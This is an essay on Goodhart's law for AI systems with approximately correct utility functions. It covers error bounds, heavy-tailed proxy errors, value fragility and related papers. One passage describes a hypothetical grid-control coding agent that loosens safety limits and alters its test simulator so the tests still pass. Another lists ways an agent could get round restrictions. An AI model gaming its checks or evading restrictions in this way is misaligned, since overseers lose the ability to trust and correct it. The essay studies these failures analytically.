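# Goodhart's law in AI systems whose utility function is only approximately correct

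## The argument and its premises

Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people use the measure as a target. For example, a school that pays teachers by exam results may get better results without better-educated pupils. The law began as a remark about monetary policy. In AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what their designers and users want, it is the core of an old argument for expecting trouble from capable machines. The argument is that if a system's goal is almost right and the system keeps getting better at reaching goals, the small mistake in the goal eventually does large harm.

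The argument assumes a particular kind of machine, and much of the disagreement over the argument is about whether real AI systems are of that kind.

### An agent in three parts

A program that picks driving routes can be built from three parts. Its belief module, or world model, uses a map and traffic forecasts to predict how a trip along any given route would go. Its utility function scores each predicted trip by the number of minutes saved against a fixed allowance. Its planner searches through the possible routes, and the program returns the one with the highest score. An agent like this is modular, meaning that an engineer can load better traffic data or install a faster search without changing the utility function.

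In symbols, the agent picks the action

a* = arg max over a of Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

where a is an action (a route), o is an outcome (a trip as it might turn out), P(o | a) is the probability that the belief module gives to the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the score. The sum runs over all outcomes. The planner is the "arg max", an operation that returns whichever action has the highest total. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, treat arg max as the simplest model of optimisation and most other kinds as variants of it.

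Besides speed, the driver wants to stay on public roads, avoid the school at half past three, and not meet a tractor on a single-track lane. The true utility, V, is a function that would score trips by everything she wants. U is then a proxy utility for V, and the error on any trip is U minus V, with both on the same scale. The error is positive when U rates the trip too high and negative when U rates it too low. An error that is the same on every route does no harm, because it doesn't change the ranking. Among a dozen main-road routes the errors may well be nearly the same, so the fastest of them is also close to the best.

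If the engineers extend the search to every passable stretch of tarmac in the county, and add hospital forecourts and farm tracks to the map, the fastest route may run across a forecourt. U has not changed. It always over-rated forecourts, but the older program's search never reached one.

### Five premises

Spelled out, the argument goes like this:

1. The agent separates into beliefs, a planner and a utility function.
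2. The utility function U is close to V but not equal to it.
3. Engineers improve the beliefs and the planner, and leave U alone.
4. Stronger optimisation of U finds outcomes where U and V part, and in particular outcomes that U over-rates.
5. So V eventually falls, even while U goes on rising.

Premise 5 is a premise rather than a conclusion because it doesn't follow from the other four. V might fall behind U and still rise. For example, a driver whose program keeps finding faster routes, each a bit less pleasant than its score suggests, may be disappointed by every route even though each one leaves him better off. V falls only if the errors have a further property, roughly that at high enough scores they grow at the expense of true value. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects for a high proxy score, for instance how many options it compares. Over-optimisation is raising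 the proxy past the point at which V starts to fall. Premise 5 amounts to the claim that enough pressure leads to over-optimisation.

Each premise can fail separately. Premise 2 is vague without a definition of "close", which the next section discusses. Better planning and better beliefs affect errors differently, so premise 4 has a section for each. Experiments in which researchers strengthen the system while keeping the proxy fixed provide evidence about premises 4 and 5. Most proposed remedies try to block the step from premise 4 to premise 5. Premise 1 is in doubt if trained neural networks don't have separate beliefs, planning and goals, and premise 3 is in doubt if engineers correct faulty objectives as they go. The report discusses both objections, then compares the whole argument with the record of recent systems in 2025 and 2026.

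### Where the argument comes from

Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how the British public's demand for money depended on incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending, since interest rates alone could apparently control lending. Then, in 1972 and 1973, lending and the broad measure of money grew far faster than the equation predicted. Goodhart recalls in his memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997), that his equation broke down within a couple of years, while the one for a narrower measure of money held up. Other developed countries had similar trouble, and the measure that failed worst was almost always the one the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

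At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart stated this pattern in what he calls a "jocular footnote", which says that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". A bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his conference paper, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", as the first to mention the law. The shorter wording about a measure that becomes a target came later. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a reposted encyclopedia entry apparently by Goodhart, credits it to Strathern in 1997.

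The monetary episode probably doesn't support the argument about AI very much. On Goodhart's own account, much of the trouble came from banks changing their behaviour. Once free of controls, they competed for deposits by paying so much interest that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money straight back. His critics blamed lax monetary policy instead. On either account, nobody was searching a fixed scoring function for its highest value. The episode gives the AI argument a name and an analogy, but premise 4 still needs to be shown to hold for a single optimising machine.

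*Goodhart's Curse*, an entry by the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, combines Goodhart's law with the "optimizer's curse" from decision analysis. If someone makes noisy estimates of what many options are worth and picks the one that looks best, they have probably picked one whose estimate was too high. In the entry's example, five actions are each worth 10, with estimates that are typically off by 2, and another five are each worth −20, with estimates that are typically off by 100. The estimates are unbiased. A short calculation shows that the action with the highest estimate will be one of the bad five about nine times in ten, so picking it yields an average true value of about −17, compared with −5 for choosing at random.

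In the AI version, mistakes in the definition of U correspond to the noise. A more capable system searches a larger space of possibilities, so it is more likely to find loopholes, including small ones that a weaker system would miss. It can do this without malice, just by looking for very high values of U, which are disproportionately found where U is wrong.

Arbital says the exact conditions under which this happens "have not yet been written out in a convincing way". A machine that maximised smiles as a proxy for happiness might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces and no happiness, whereas a machine that maximised happiness would still produce more smiles than usual. So a very good outcome by V may score fairly well on U even when the best outcome by U is worthless by V. The entry presents this asymmetry only as a hint about the missing conditions.

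In AI Impacts' interview *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah, an AI safety researcher then at Berkeley, said that "most of the classic arguments" suppose an AI with a very good general intelligence that can optimise any utility function, and conclude that plugging in an incorrect one leads to catastrophe. He objected that current systems do not seem to divide into a general intelligence and a separate utility function. He added that this lowered his confidence in the arguments but did not show that AI is safe. His summary makes explicit an assumption that Arbital makes without much comment, that the finished AI has an identifiable utility function.

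### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

"U and V part" covers several different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: selecting for a high proxy also selects for whatever noise separates the proxy from the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players on height alone gets a team less skilled than its height would suggest.
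- Extremal: very high proxy values turn up in conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. A wind gauge reads too low beyond its design limits, so a rule that links its readings to storm damage, learned in ordinary weather, fails in a hurricane.
- Causal: somebody raises the proxy in a way that does nothing for the goal. Umbrellas and rain go together, but carrying an umbrella won't make it rain.
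- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the proxy. British officials in colonial India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

(The basketball and umbrella cases come from Demski and Garrabrant.)

These four kinds give the argument very unequal support. In the regressional case, suppose U equals V plus noise, and both V and the noise follow bell curves centred on zero with the same spread. Then the expected V is half of U, so an option with a U of 4 has an expected V of 2, and one with a U of 6 has an expected V of 3. U overstates the value of both options, but picking the highest U is still the best policy, so premise 4 is true and premise 5 is false. The regressional effect isn't always this mild. In the ten-action example above, the worst options also had the noisiest estimates, and selection did real harm. *Some Comments on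 “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of the list, denies that the regressional effect is Goodhart's law at all, and adds that the list omits several other kinds, many of which involve one party delegating to another.

Extremal effects can make true utility fall even when the proxy is excellent in ordinary cases. Let the proxy U and the true utility V each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with a correlation of 0.8, and suppose that outcomes are possible only inside the circle U² + V² < 25. The outcome with the highest U among a hundred random draws will typically have a U of about 2.5 and a V of about 2. More draws improve both for a while. But no outcome with a U of 4.8 can have a V above 1.4, and as U approaches its ceiling of 5, V has to approach 0, which is also the average V of a random draw. A wide enough search therefore loses everything that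 the narrower search gained, and checking the proxy against a few thousand typical outcomes would have given an engineer no reason to expect this.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest, without giving measurements, that the four kinds tend to appear in roughly this order as optimisation gets stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. If this order is even roughly right, a U that passes its tests in a weak system has passed only the easier tests, and premise 3 becomes more dangerous because engineers have no visible reason to revise it. They also point out that adversaries can arise inside the system, since a search over a rich enough space of plans or programs can turn up some that behave like agents with other goals.

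### Whether people have a true utility

Premises 2, 4 and 5 all refer to V, and some writers on alignment deny that people have one. People don't have a ready-made scoring function in their heads. To construct one, somebody has to decide what counts as the person, what to do when her stated preferences change from day to day, and how to extend them to situations she has never met. Different decisions give different functions, and nothing obviously makes one of them the real V. Demski and Garrabrant describe a related difficulty using the example of an adult who tries to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler may be too inconsistent to have goals, or its goals may make no sense in the adult's picture of the world, and the adult can make it seem to want almost anything by choosing how to ask. A much more capable AI might find adults just as hard to interpret.

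The usual answer is that someone arguing that a plan fails can make assumptions that favour the plan. Here, the best case is that a perfectly definite V exists and that the engineers have come close to it. If optimisation spoils the result even then, the plan is not saved if V was never definite and the engineers had nothing exact to approximate.

This seems right, but it applies only to designers who plan to find the correct function and maximise it. It leaves open how a system would fare if its designers never tried to match a V. Without V, "V falls" also needs another meaning, and the most workable is probably that an outcome gets worse on every reasonable way of filling in V. The driver may never have decided how many minutes a quiet street is worth to her, but no plausible version of her preferences favours blocking an ambulance bay. In cases like that, the argument still holds if V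 is shorthand for all the candidates. Where the candidates differ from one another by more than U differs from any of them, it is hard to say what it would mean for U to be slightly wrong.

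## How close to correct a utility function must be

Suppose V exists and is perfectly definite. Premise 2, that U is close to V, can still mean several things. On the strictest reading, the argument fails because even a perfect planner can do very little harm. On looser readings, which are nearer to what an engineer could check, one mistake in ten thousand can ruin the result.

### A limit on every error

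Say that U is never wrong by more than some amount e, for any outcome at all. Let x be the outcome with the highest U among those the agent can reach, and let y be the one with the highest V. Then:

- V(x) ≥ U(x) − e, because U over-rates x by at most e.
- U(x) ≥ U(y), because x has the highest U.
- U(y) ≥ V(y) − e, because U under-rates y by at most e.

Together these give V(x) ≥ V(y) − 2e. The agent loses at most 2e of true utility compared with the best it could have done, however strong its planner is. Over-optimisation is still possible, since a wider search may replace a good option with a slightly worse one whose utility U overestimates, but the drop in true utility cannot exceed 2e. The same limit holds for actions with uncertain results, because the average of errors that are all smaller than e is also smaller than e.

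The guarantee weakens as e, the limit on the utility function's error, grows. If the true utility V runs from 0 to 10, an e of 0.5 keeps the agent within 1 point of the best outcome, and an e of 5 guarantees nothing. The limit also has to hold for every outcome the agent can reach, including outcomes nobody has thought of.

The three lines also show that U can under-rate bad and mediocre outcomes by any amount without doing harm, because the loss is at most the error on x minus the error on y. Over-rating any outcome, or under-rating the very best ones, can do harm.

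### A small error on average

An engineer who can't check every outcome may check a sample and work out the average error, but a small average error doesn't stop a planner from choosing a plan that U badly over-rates. Suppose there are 10,000 plans, each with a true value V between 0 and 10. U is exactly right about 9,999 of them and over-rates the last one by 100, so its average error is only 0.01. But the over-rated plan scores at least 100 and no other plan scores above 10, so a planner that searches all 10,000 will pick the over-rated one.

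A weaker planner would probably never find the faulty plan. The table assumes that the planner compares a random selection of plans, that the sound plans have V spread evenly from 0 to 10, and that the faulty plan has a V of 0.

| Plans compared | Chance of meeting the faulty plan | Average U of the chosen plan | Average V of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 9.2 | 9.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 10.8 | 9.8 |
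| 1,000 | 10% | 19.0 | 9.0 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 100 | 0 |

U increases with each row of the table, while V rises to a peak and then collapses. An engineer who tests 100 plans at random has a 99% chance of finding no error.

The average error of 0.01 gives every plan equal weight, but the average error among the plans that the full search picks is 100. The size of the individual errors also matters. If U had over-rated a plan worth 3 by only 5 points, the plan would have scored 8 and the full search would not have picked it. So a small average error is dangerous mainly when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that its extreme values are rare but far larger than they would be under a bell curve.

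### Agreement on familiar cases

Often an engineer doesn't even know how closely U matches V on average over all plans. She knows only that they match on the cases people have looked at, such as the dozen main-road routes in the driver's county. A planner that keeps to those cases does no harm. If it goes beyond them, the match puts no limit on the loss unless something connects the unfamiliar cases to the familiar ones.

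Smoothness would be one such connection. Suppose that any two outcomes at a distance d from each other differ by at most k × d in both V and U. If U is exactly right about every familiar outcome, then its error at a distance d from the nearest of them is at most 2kd, and by the earlier derivation a planner that never goes further than d loses at most 4kd. This guarantee covers outcomes that nobody has checked, but it needs a notion of distance on which true utility doesn't jump, which can be hard to find. Distance on a map can fail, for example, because true utility may change sharply between a road and a hospital forecourt ten metres away.

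### Are human values fragile?

A utility function can also be close to the right one by having nearly the same description. The long-running dispute over whether human values are "fragile" is about this kind of closeness. Yudkowsky's 2009 essay *Value is Fragile* claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by goals that inherit human morals in detail. He imagines minds that have almost all of human values but lack one component. A mind without boredom replays its single best experience for ever. A mind that cares how discovery and love feel, but not whether they are real, discovers nothing and loves nobody. A mind that places no value on conscious experience makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them. The Alignment Forum entry *complexity of value* compares getting almost all of human values right to dialling nine of a phone number's ten digits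 correctly, which doesn't connect you to someone 90% similar to your friend.

Yudkowsky claims only that several such omissions would be fatal, not that every one would. He also says that the essay mostly states a conclusion and that the supporting arguments are spread across his earlier posts. In the essay *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith tries to give a more formal argument, using the extremal version of Goodhart's law. Once the search is wide enough for U and V to diverge, a maximal U is no longer evidence of a high V, and the expected V is the average over all the options. A random arrangement of matter is worth roughly nothing to most people, so the future that maximises U is also worth roughly nothing to them.

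The argument is weak where it moves from the claim that U and true utility diverge to the claim that a maximal U is no evidence at all of high true utility. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument isn't airtight and that someone would need to explain when and why the correlation breaks down. The last step also depends on whose values are at stake, since someone who cares only about preventing suffering might be content with a universe of random matter.

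Carlsmith also points out that the argument has no obvious limit on how small a difference in values it applies to. Some of his friends would endorse a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or a life inside an experience machine, and the argument implies that their values would wreck the future by Yudkowsky's standards. At the extreme, it implies that people couldn't trust even their later selves, because reading a book might slightly shift their values. Carlsmith thinks that plenty of humans would do much better than that. If he is right, the argument is too strong, and some differences in values must be survivable. His view is an intuition, though, since nobody has observed one person's values steer a whole civilisation without opposition.

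Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, starts from the same differences between people. Human values occupy a region rather than a point, and even one person might end up at different places in it depending on how her reflection went. A future run by an AI whose values fell inside this region would be no worse, on average, than one run by other people. The case for AI risk therefore has to show that an AI's values would be too far from human values, not just that engineers can't match them perfectly. Grace calls this distance d, and nobody knows how small it must be.

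Grace also thinks Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of mistake. Leaving out boredom is like forgetting the nose when drawing a face from memory, which a neural network trained on photographs doesn't do. She shows eight unselected faces from a website of computer-generated portraits, and all of them have noses, though she did once see a face made of neon green goo. If AI systems learn values as well as they learn faces, their errors might be about as large as a slightly different concept of justice. She can't think of a utility function that is close enough to a human one to survive training but would still be disastrous. She makes an exception for a system that only pretends to have the values its trainers want, because its real values could be almost anything.

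The analogy with faces supports less than it seems to. A portrait generator produces typical faces, so it tests how small the errors are on ordinary cases. It isn't asked for the image that a face-scoring network would rate highest out of all possible images, which might well not look like a face. A commenter on *but exactly how complex and fragile*, an earlier post by Grace, made essentially this objection, arguing that any maximiser would find "bugs" to exploit in its model of human morality. Grace's reply works well against the claim that every small error is fatal, but less well against an agent that searches for the errors.

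The similarity of two utility functions' descriptions does not show whether maximising one will produce good results by the other. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a short research note, observes that putting a minus sign in front of a utility function changes about one bit of its description and produces the worst possible result. Other small changes do almost no harm. Suppose the true utility is V = −(x − 3)², which is highest at x = 3, and the AI's approximation is U = −(x − 3.1)². An agent that maximises U chooses 3.1 and loses 0.01 of true utility. The error, U − V, is 0.2x − 0.61, which grows without limit as x grows, so U badly over-rates very large values of x. But U still gives those values very low scores, so the agent never chooses them. This shows that a limit on every error, though sufficient for safety, is not necessary. The note guesses that a substantial share of the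 approximations that might end up in an AI would be catastrophic, and that a substantial share would turn out well. That seems reasonable, but the note does not estimate either share.

### How much information a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) measures closeness by how many bits of information the proxy carries about the true reward. In its model, the designers give the agent a "consequentialist" proxy, meaning one that scores outcomes regardless of how they came about. The agent then learns exactly which actions lead to which outcomes and picks the course of action with the highest expected proxy score. It is the modular agent of the classic argument, with perfect beliefs and a perfect planner.

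The definition of catastrophe uses two benchmarks. The first is the expected true reward from an agent that knows nothing about the world or about what people want. For example, a robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The second is the expected true reward when an extremely capable agent maximises a scoring function unrelated to human wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. In the model, the second reward is far lower than the first, and a catastrophe is any expected true reward below a safety threshold set between the two.

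To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

bits ≥ (1/p) × [T log₂(T/B) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − B))]

T is the safety threshold, and B is the benchmark for maximising an unrelated scoring function, plus half a standard deviation. p measures how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the ways the world might be, and p is the largest of these averages. The quantity in square brackets is a KL divergence, which measures how different two weighted coins are, one landing heads with probability T and the other with probability B.

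A simplified version of the proof shows where the 1/p comes from. A weighted coin is tossed for each outcome to decide whether it is good or bad. The outcomes are then dealt at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers must choose the proxy before they know which group that is, and the agent will pursue the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score. So the proxy must rank a good outcome first in a large share of the groups, and because the coin tosses are independent, getting one group right doesn't help with the next.

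Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that runs the software of an electricity grid. Its proxy counts power cuts and checks whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues accept that designers could patch this or any other single failure once they noticed it, but worry about how many failures are possible. They suggest that describing one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

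The formula produces numbers that large only when B or p is extremely small. With T at 0.5, B at 0.001 and p at one in a million, it requires about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, roughly the text of a novel. For the bracket alone to reach a terabyte, B would have to be so close to zero that 1/B had trillions of digits. B could plausibly be that small if the outcomes include every possible string of log data, since nearly all of those strings are gibberish. But a designer could rule out the gibberish with a short rule, which the theorem doesn't allow for because it treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other. A far smaller p would also make the requirement enormous, but it has the same difficulty.

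The paper recognises that this independence is a limitation and proves a second version in which outcomes fall into clusters of equal value. An agent that learns the value of one outcome then knows the value of its whole cluster. The paper argues that this barely helps, on the assumption that the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. Suppose instead that a cluster holds a million outcomes, such as a million different logs of a year without blackouts, and that each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is attainable is then about 63%, and the multiplier 1/p falls from a million to about 1.6. The real world is probably somewhere between these extremes, and the size of the bound depends heavily on where.

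The theorem also assumes that knowing what is attainable reveals nothing about what is good. This is doubtful, because people have spent centuries arranging the world to suit themselves. And it assumes that the proxy never changes after the agent starts to learn, so it doesn't cover cases where designers keep correcting the objective, which the paper lists as a promising remedy.

They say in the abstract that the results apply to any objective that modern industrial AI development produces. In the conclusion they are more careful, noting that engineers often stop training early and then freeze the system, which afterwards isn't explicitly maximising anything. They leave the safety of such systems to future work. The paper does establish that a perfect maximiser of a fixed proxy needs a lot of information if values don't generalise from one outcome to another. Grace and Yudkowsky disagree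 about how far values generalise, and the theorem assumes an answer.

### When a weak agent can use a poor proxy

The same paper contains a more hopeful result, called "Goldilocks' Law". It applies to an agent that starts from the best uninformed behaviour and is penalised for moving away from it, rather than to a perfect maximiser. A number λ sets how much the proxy score counts against the penalty, and so represents optimisation pressure. However few bits the designers can supply, some proxy within that limit and some λ above zero let the agent do better than any uninformed behaviour. The result requires only that the uninformed policies the agent starts from sometimes differ in true value.

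The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus a lot of independent noise. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy. As λ starts to rise, the agent shifts towards policies with higher proxy scores. The noise cancels on average but the true reward component doesn't, so true reward must rise at first. It rises faster the more the available policies differ in true reward.

This result shows only that a suitable proxy exists. The proxy an engineer has may not be suitable, and the gain could be tiny. It also doesn't establish how much optimization pressure is too much. In the 10,000-plan example, true utility peaks when the planner compares about 100 plans, but finding that peak requires knowing how many faulty plans there are and how bad they are. An engineer who knew that would probably have done most of the work needed to correct U.

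### What a model of extinction would have to contain

Some versions of the classic argument end in human extinction, which is a much more specific outcome than a low V. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) defines the weak version of "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law" as the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, leads to extinction. It is weak because it covers only what happens as optimisation increases without limit. A quantitative version would specify how much optimisation of a given goal leads to extinction. The paper takes no position on whether even the weak version is true.

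Instead they ask what a formal model would need before it could test the usual reasoning. That reasoning is that any specification of human values will be imperfect, that an imperfect goal gives an agent reason to take the world apart for resources, that people can't survive this, and that a powerful enough agent will get round any restrictions. For each step, the model needs a corresponding feature:

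- Concepts such as "human" or "harm" can't be basic building blocks. A model in which the agent chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" assumes away the difficulty of specifying them.
- The agent must be able to modify or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes must represent human extinction.
- The agent must have at least one way round restrictions: other agents to work through, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are physically part of the world it acts on, or features of the world that its designers don't know about.

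The model's builders must also have tried to make it reasonably accurate. For a proof, experts must be able to work out what the agent would do under each goal. Each of the other features makes this harder, and none of the environments that Kovarik and colleagues use to illustrate the list can be solved this way. The real world has all the other features and can't be solved either. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that current scientific methods might therefore be unable to show whether the extinction risk is real, since the obvious experiment would mean building the dangerous system.

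By this standard, the 10,000 plans have no bearing on extinction, and the model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* has little bearing on it. The model's outcomes are abstract points with rewards, it contains nothing an agent could dismantle, and a catastrophe is an expected reward below a threshold. A different argument for extinction might need a different list, although Kovarik and colleagues expect much of theirs to carry over. Simple models can still show how an agent can lose most of what its designers wanted, which is all that premise 5 claims. An argument for extinction also needs premises about resources, power and human dependence on the environment, and we can't tell whether those are true from how close U is to V.

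## What better planning does to the errors

In the example of 10,000 plans, U was exactly right about every plan but one. A more typical U is a little wrong about everything, and then the effect of a stronger search depends on how large the errors are, how often the very large ones occur, and which plans they fall on. To isolate the search, suppose that the agent predicts the result of every plan correctly and that U never changes. The planner draws N plans at random and picks the one with the highest score, where

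U = V + error

A better planner is simply one with a larger N.

### Errors on a bell curve

The mildest case is the regressional one from earlier, in which V and the error are independent bell curves with the same spread, and half of a winning score is error on average. If both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the top scorer among 100 plans has a U of about 3.5 and a V of about 1.8. Among 10,000 plans, those figures rise to about 5.4 and 2.7. As the planner improves, its plans fall further short of their scores, but V still rises.

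*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a general formula. If ρ is the correlation between U and V, a share ρ² of the winning score is genuine, whatever N is, and the score grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln N). The genuine part therefore also grows with N, but slowly. In this example, where ρ² is one half, going from 10,000 plans to a million raises V from 2.7 to 3.4. The paper nevertheless concludes that stronger optimisation doesn't help and that only better proxies do.

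The shortfall is the optimizer's curse, which Arbital's argument borrows from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006) wrote *The Optimizer's Curse* about decision makers who choose between projects using, say, a $50,000 consulting study. In their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, every option is worth 0, and the estimates are right on average with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who picks the option with the highest estimate gets, on average, 0.85 less than expected when there are three options and 1.54 less when there are ten.

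The disappointment shrinks when the options differ in true value. With three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. The disappointment also shrinks when the errors are positively correlated. Suppose two equally good options each have an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the decision maker picks an option whose estimate is too high. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the average disappointment is zero.

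Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that the curse is general. The winning option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is at most as high. So the winner's estimate exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best option's does, and the best option's gap averages zero. The proof shows only that the winner's estimate is too high on average, not that V falls as the number of options grows. The optimizer's curse therefore supports premise 4 but leaves premise 5 open.

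### Heavy-tailed errors

The next example keeps V on its bell curve but changes the errors. Each plan's error is a number drawn at random for that plan, minus 1.5. The number exceeds x with probability 1/x³, for any x of at least 1, and subtracting 1.5 makes the errors average zero. Most of these errors are small, but about one in a thousand is larger than 8.5, and one in a million is larger than 98.5.

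| Plans compared | Bell-curve errors: average U | Bell-curve errors: average V | Heavy-tailed errors: average U | Heavy-tailed errors: average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 28 | 0.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 134 | 0.04 |

With heavy-tailed errors, V peaks at about 1.2 when the planner compares around 20 plans, then falls back towards 0, the value of a plan picked at random, as it compares more. The usual checks don't reveal this, because the heavy-tailed errors have a slightly smaller standard deviation than the bell-curve ones (0.87 against 1) and leave U slightly more correlated with V (0.76 against 0.71). An engineer who compared the two proxies on ordinary plans might well prefer the worse one.

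The collapse happens because the most likely way to reach a very high score differs between the two kinds of error. On a bell curve, values become rare faster and faster with distance from the mean. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above it, fewer than 1% are also at least 5 above it. If the error follows a bell curve, a score of 10 made up of 5 from V and 5 from error is therefore very rare, but still about 70 billion times as likely as a score of 10 from error alone. Under the heavy tail, doubling an already huge error makes it only about eight times rarer, whereas a V of at least 5 turns up about once in 3.5 million plans, so a very high score is most likely to come from an enormous error on an ordinary plan. A plan that scores 100 almost certainly does so because of its error, and whether its V is 0 or 2 makes hardly any difference to its chance of being chosen.

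Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result for a planner that picks at random among plans with a U above some threshold. If the error is independent of V and heavy-tailed, and V has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average V of the chosen plan approaches the average V of all plans as the threshold rises. If instead the error's tail falls off faster than any exponential curve, and V has no upper limit, that average rises without limit. An earlier essay on the same mathematics, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, shows that when V is heavy-tailed too, the result depends on how the two tails compare. If they are equally heavy, a very high score is either nearly all V or nearly all error, with even odds. If V has a much heavier tail, the search finds real value.

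"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this because, as the essay notes, optimising a proxy with independent errors never gives a result worse than random, on average. Premise 5 holds in the sense that V falls from its peak, but only back to its starting level.

### Errors that cost true utility

The chosen plan's V can fall below average only if large errors tend to come with low V, but a slight connection is enough. In the heavy-tailed example, suppose each unit of error lowers V by a tenth of a unit. The correlation between U and V is still 0.73, but the plan with the highest U among 10,000 now has a V of about −2.6, and the one among a million has a V of about −13.

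When a proxy and the parts of V it leaves out compete for the same materials, time or money, pushing the proxy to an extreme uses up what the other parts need. One contributor to *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, an online discussion that Scott Garrabrant started, retells the old story of Soviet nail factories whose managers had to meet a target for the number of nails. The number of nails contributes to their economic value, but so do size and strength, and a factory can make more nails by making them tiny and useless.

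The connection can also be much harder to detect than a trade-off. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level of V. The only difference is that worse plans have slightly heavier-tailed errors. As the search considers more plans, it selects ever worse ones, and the expected V of the selected plan goes to minus infinity. An engineer who checked the bias and typical size of U's errors separately for good and bad plans would find nothing wrong.

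El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever the system has shown. The proxy, U, treats the user's own taste as ten times more resistant to this drift than it is. Across 100,000 random settings of the system, U had a correlation of 0.8 with the true utility, V. The best setting had a V of 56,539, while the setting with the highest U had a V of 986, less than 2% of that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang say that this isn't compelling evidence about real recommenders, which seems right for a model with one adjustable number. But in the simulation, a plausible mistake about people causes V to collapse, without anyone choosing a heavy-tailed error in advance.

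Light tails don't guarantee safety if the error depends on V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a standard bell curve and U is exactly right except on plans with a V between −1 and 1, where the error follows a wide bell curve centred on zero. Very high scores come almost entirely from these middling plans, because a large error is far more likely than an equally large V. The paper gives 0 as the limit of the average V as the score rises. A direct calculation gives 1, because the better middling plans still have a small advantage. Either way, a stronger search soon stops helping.

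### The weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang classify these cases by the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring fraction of plans. They call it the weak form of Goodhart's law when this correlation approaches zero as the fraction shrinks, and the strong form when it becomes negative. Their main theorems assume that the errors are independent of V, and show that the tails determine which form occurs.

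In the simplest weak case, V is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, so their expected excess over a threshold is the same for every threshold. If the errors average 0.1, selecting for high U raises the expected V from 0.5 to 0.9. Selecting for even higher U leaves the expected V at 0.9, because the higher scores come only from larger errors.

If the errors follow a power law, like those in the table, instead of an exponential distribution, V rises at first and then falls back to 0.5. Among the plans that pass, the correlation between V and score turns negative, because a plan that needs a larger error to clear the bar also tends to clear it by more. Suppose the bar is 10 and the uncentred errors exceed x with probability 1/x³. A plan with a V of 0 needs an error of at least 10, and errors that large average 15, so its average score when it passes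 is 15. A plan with a V of 1 needs an error of only 9, and errors above 9 average 13.5, so its average score is 14.5.

The paper's rule of thumb, drawn from the bounded case, is that nobody should select more strictly than the top 49% of candidates when the correlation between U and V is 0.9, and that selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. This is probably too strict as general advice. In another of the paper's examples, where both V and the errors follow power laws, V starts to fall only when selection is as strict as about one candidate in four million.

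A later paper drops the assumption of independence and also changes the names. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, judge each case by what happens to V rather than mainly by the correlation, since the correlation can fade to nothing while V keeps rising, as it does with bell-curve errors. The two papers therefore use "strong" and "weak" for different things:

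| What V does as the search gets stronger | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Majka and El-Mhamdi |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising, while its correlation with U among top plans fades | Weak | Benign |
| Rises, then levels off below its maximum | Weak | Weak |
| Rises, then falls back to the average | Strong | Weak |
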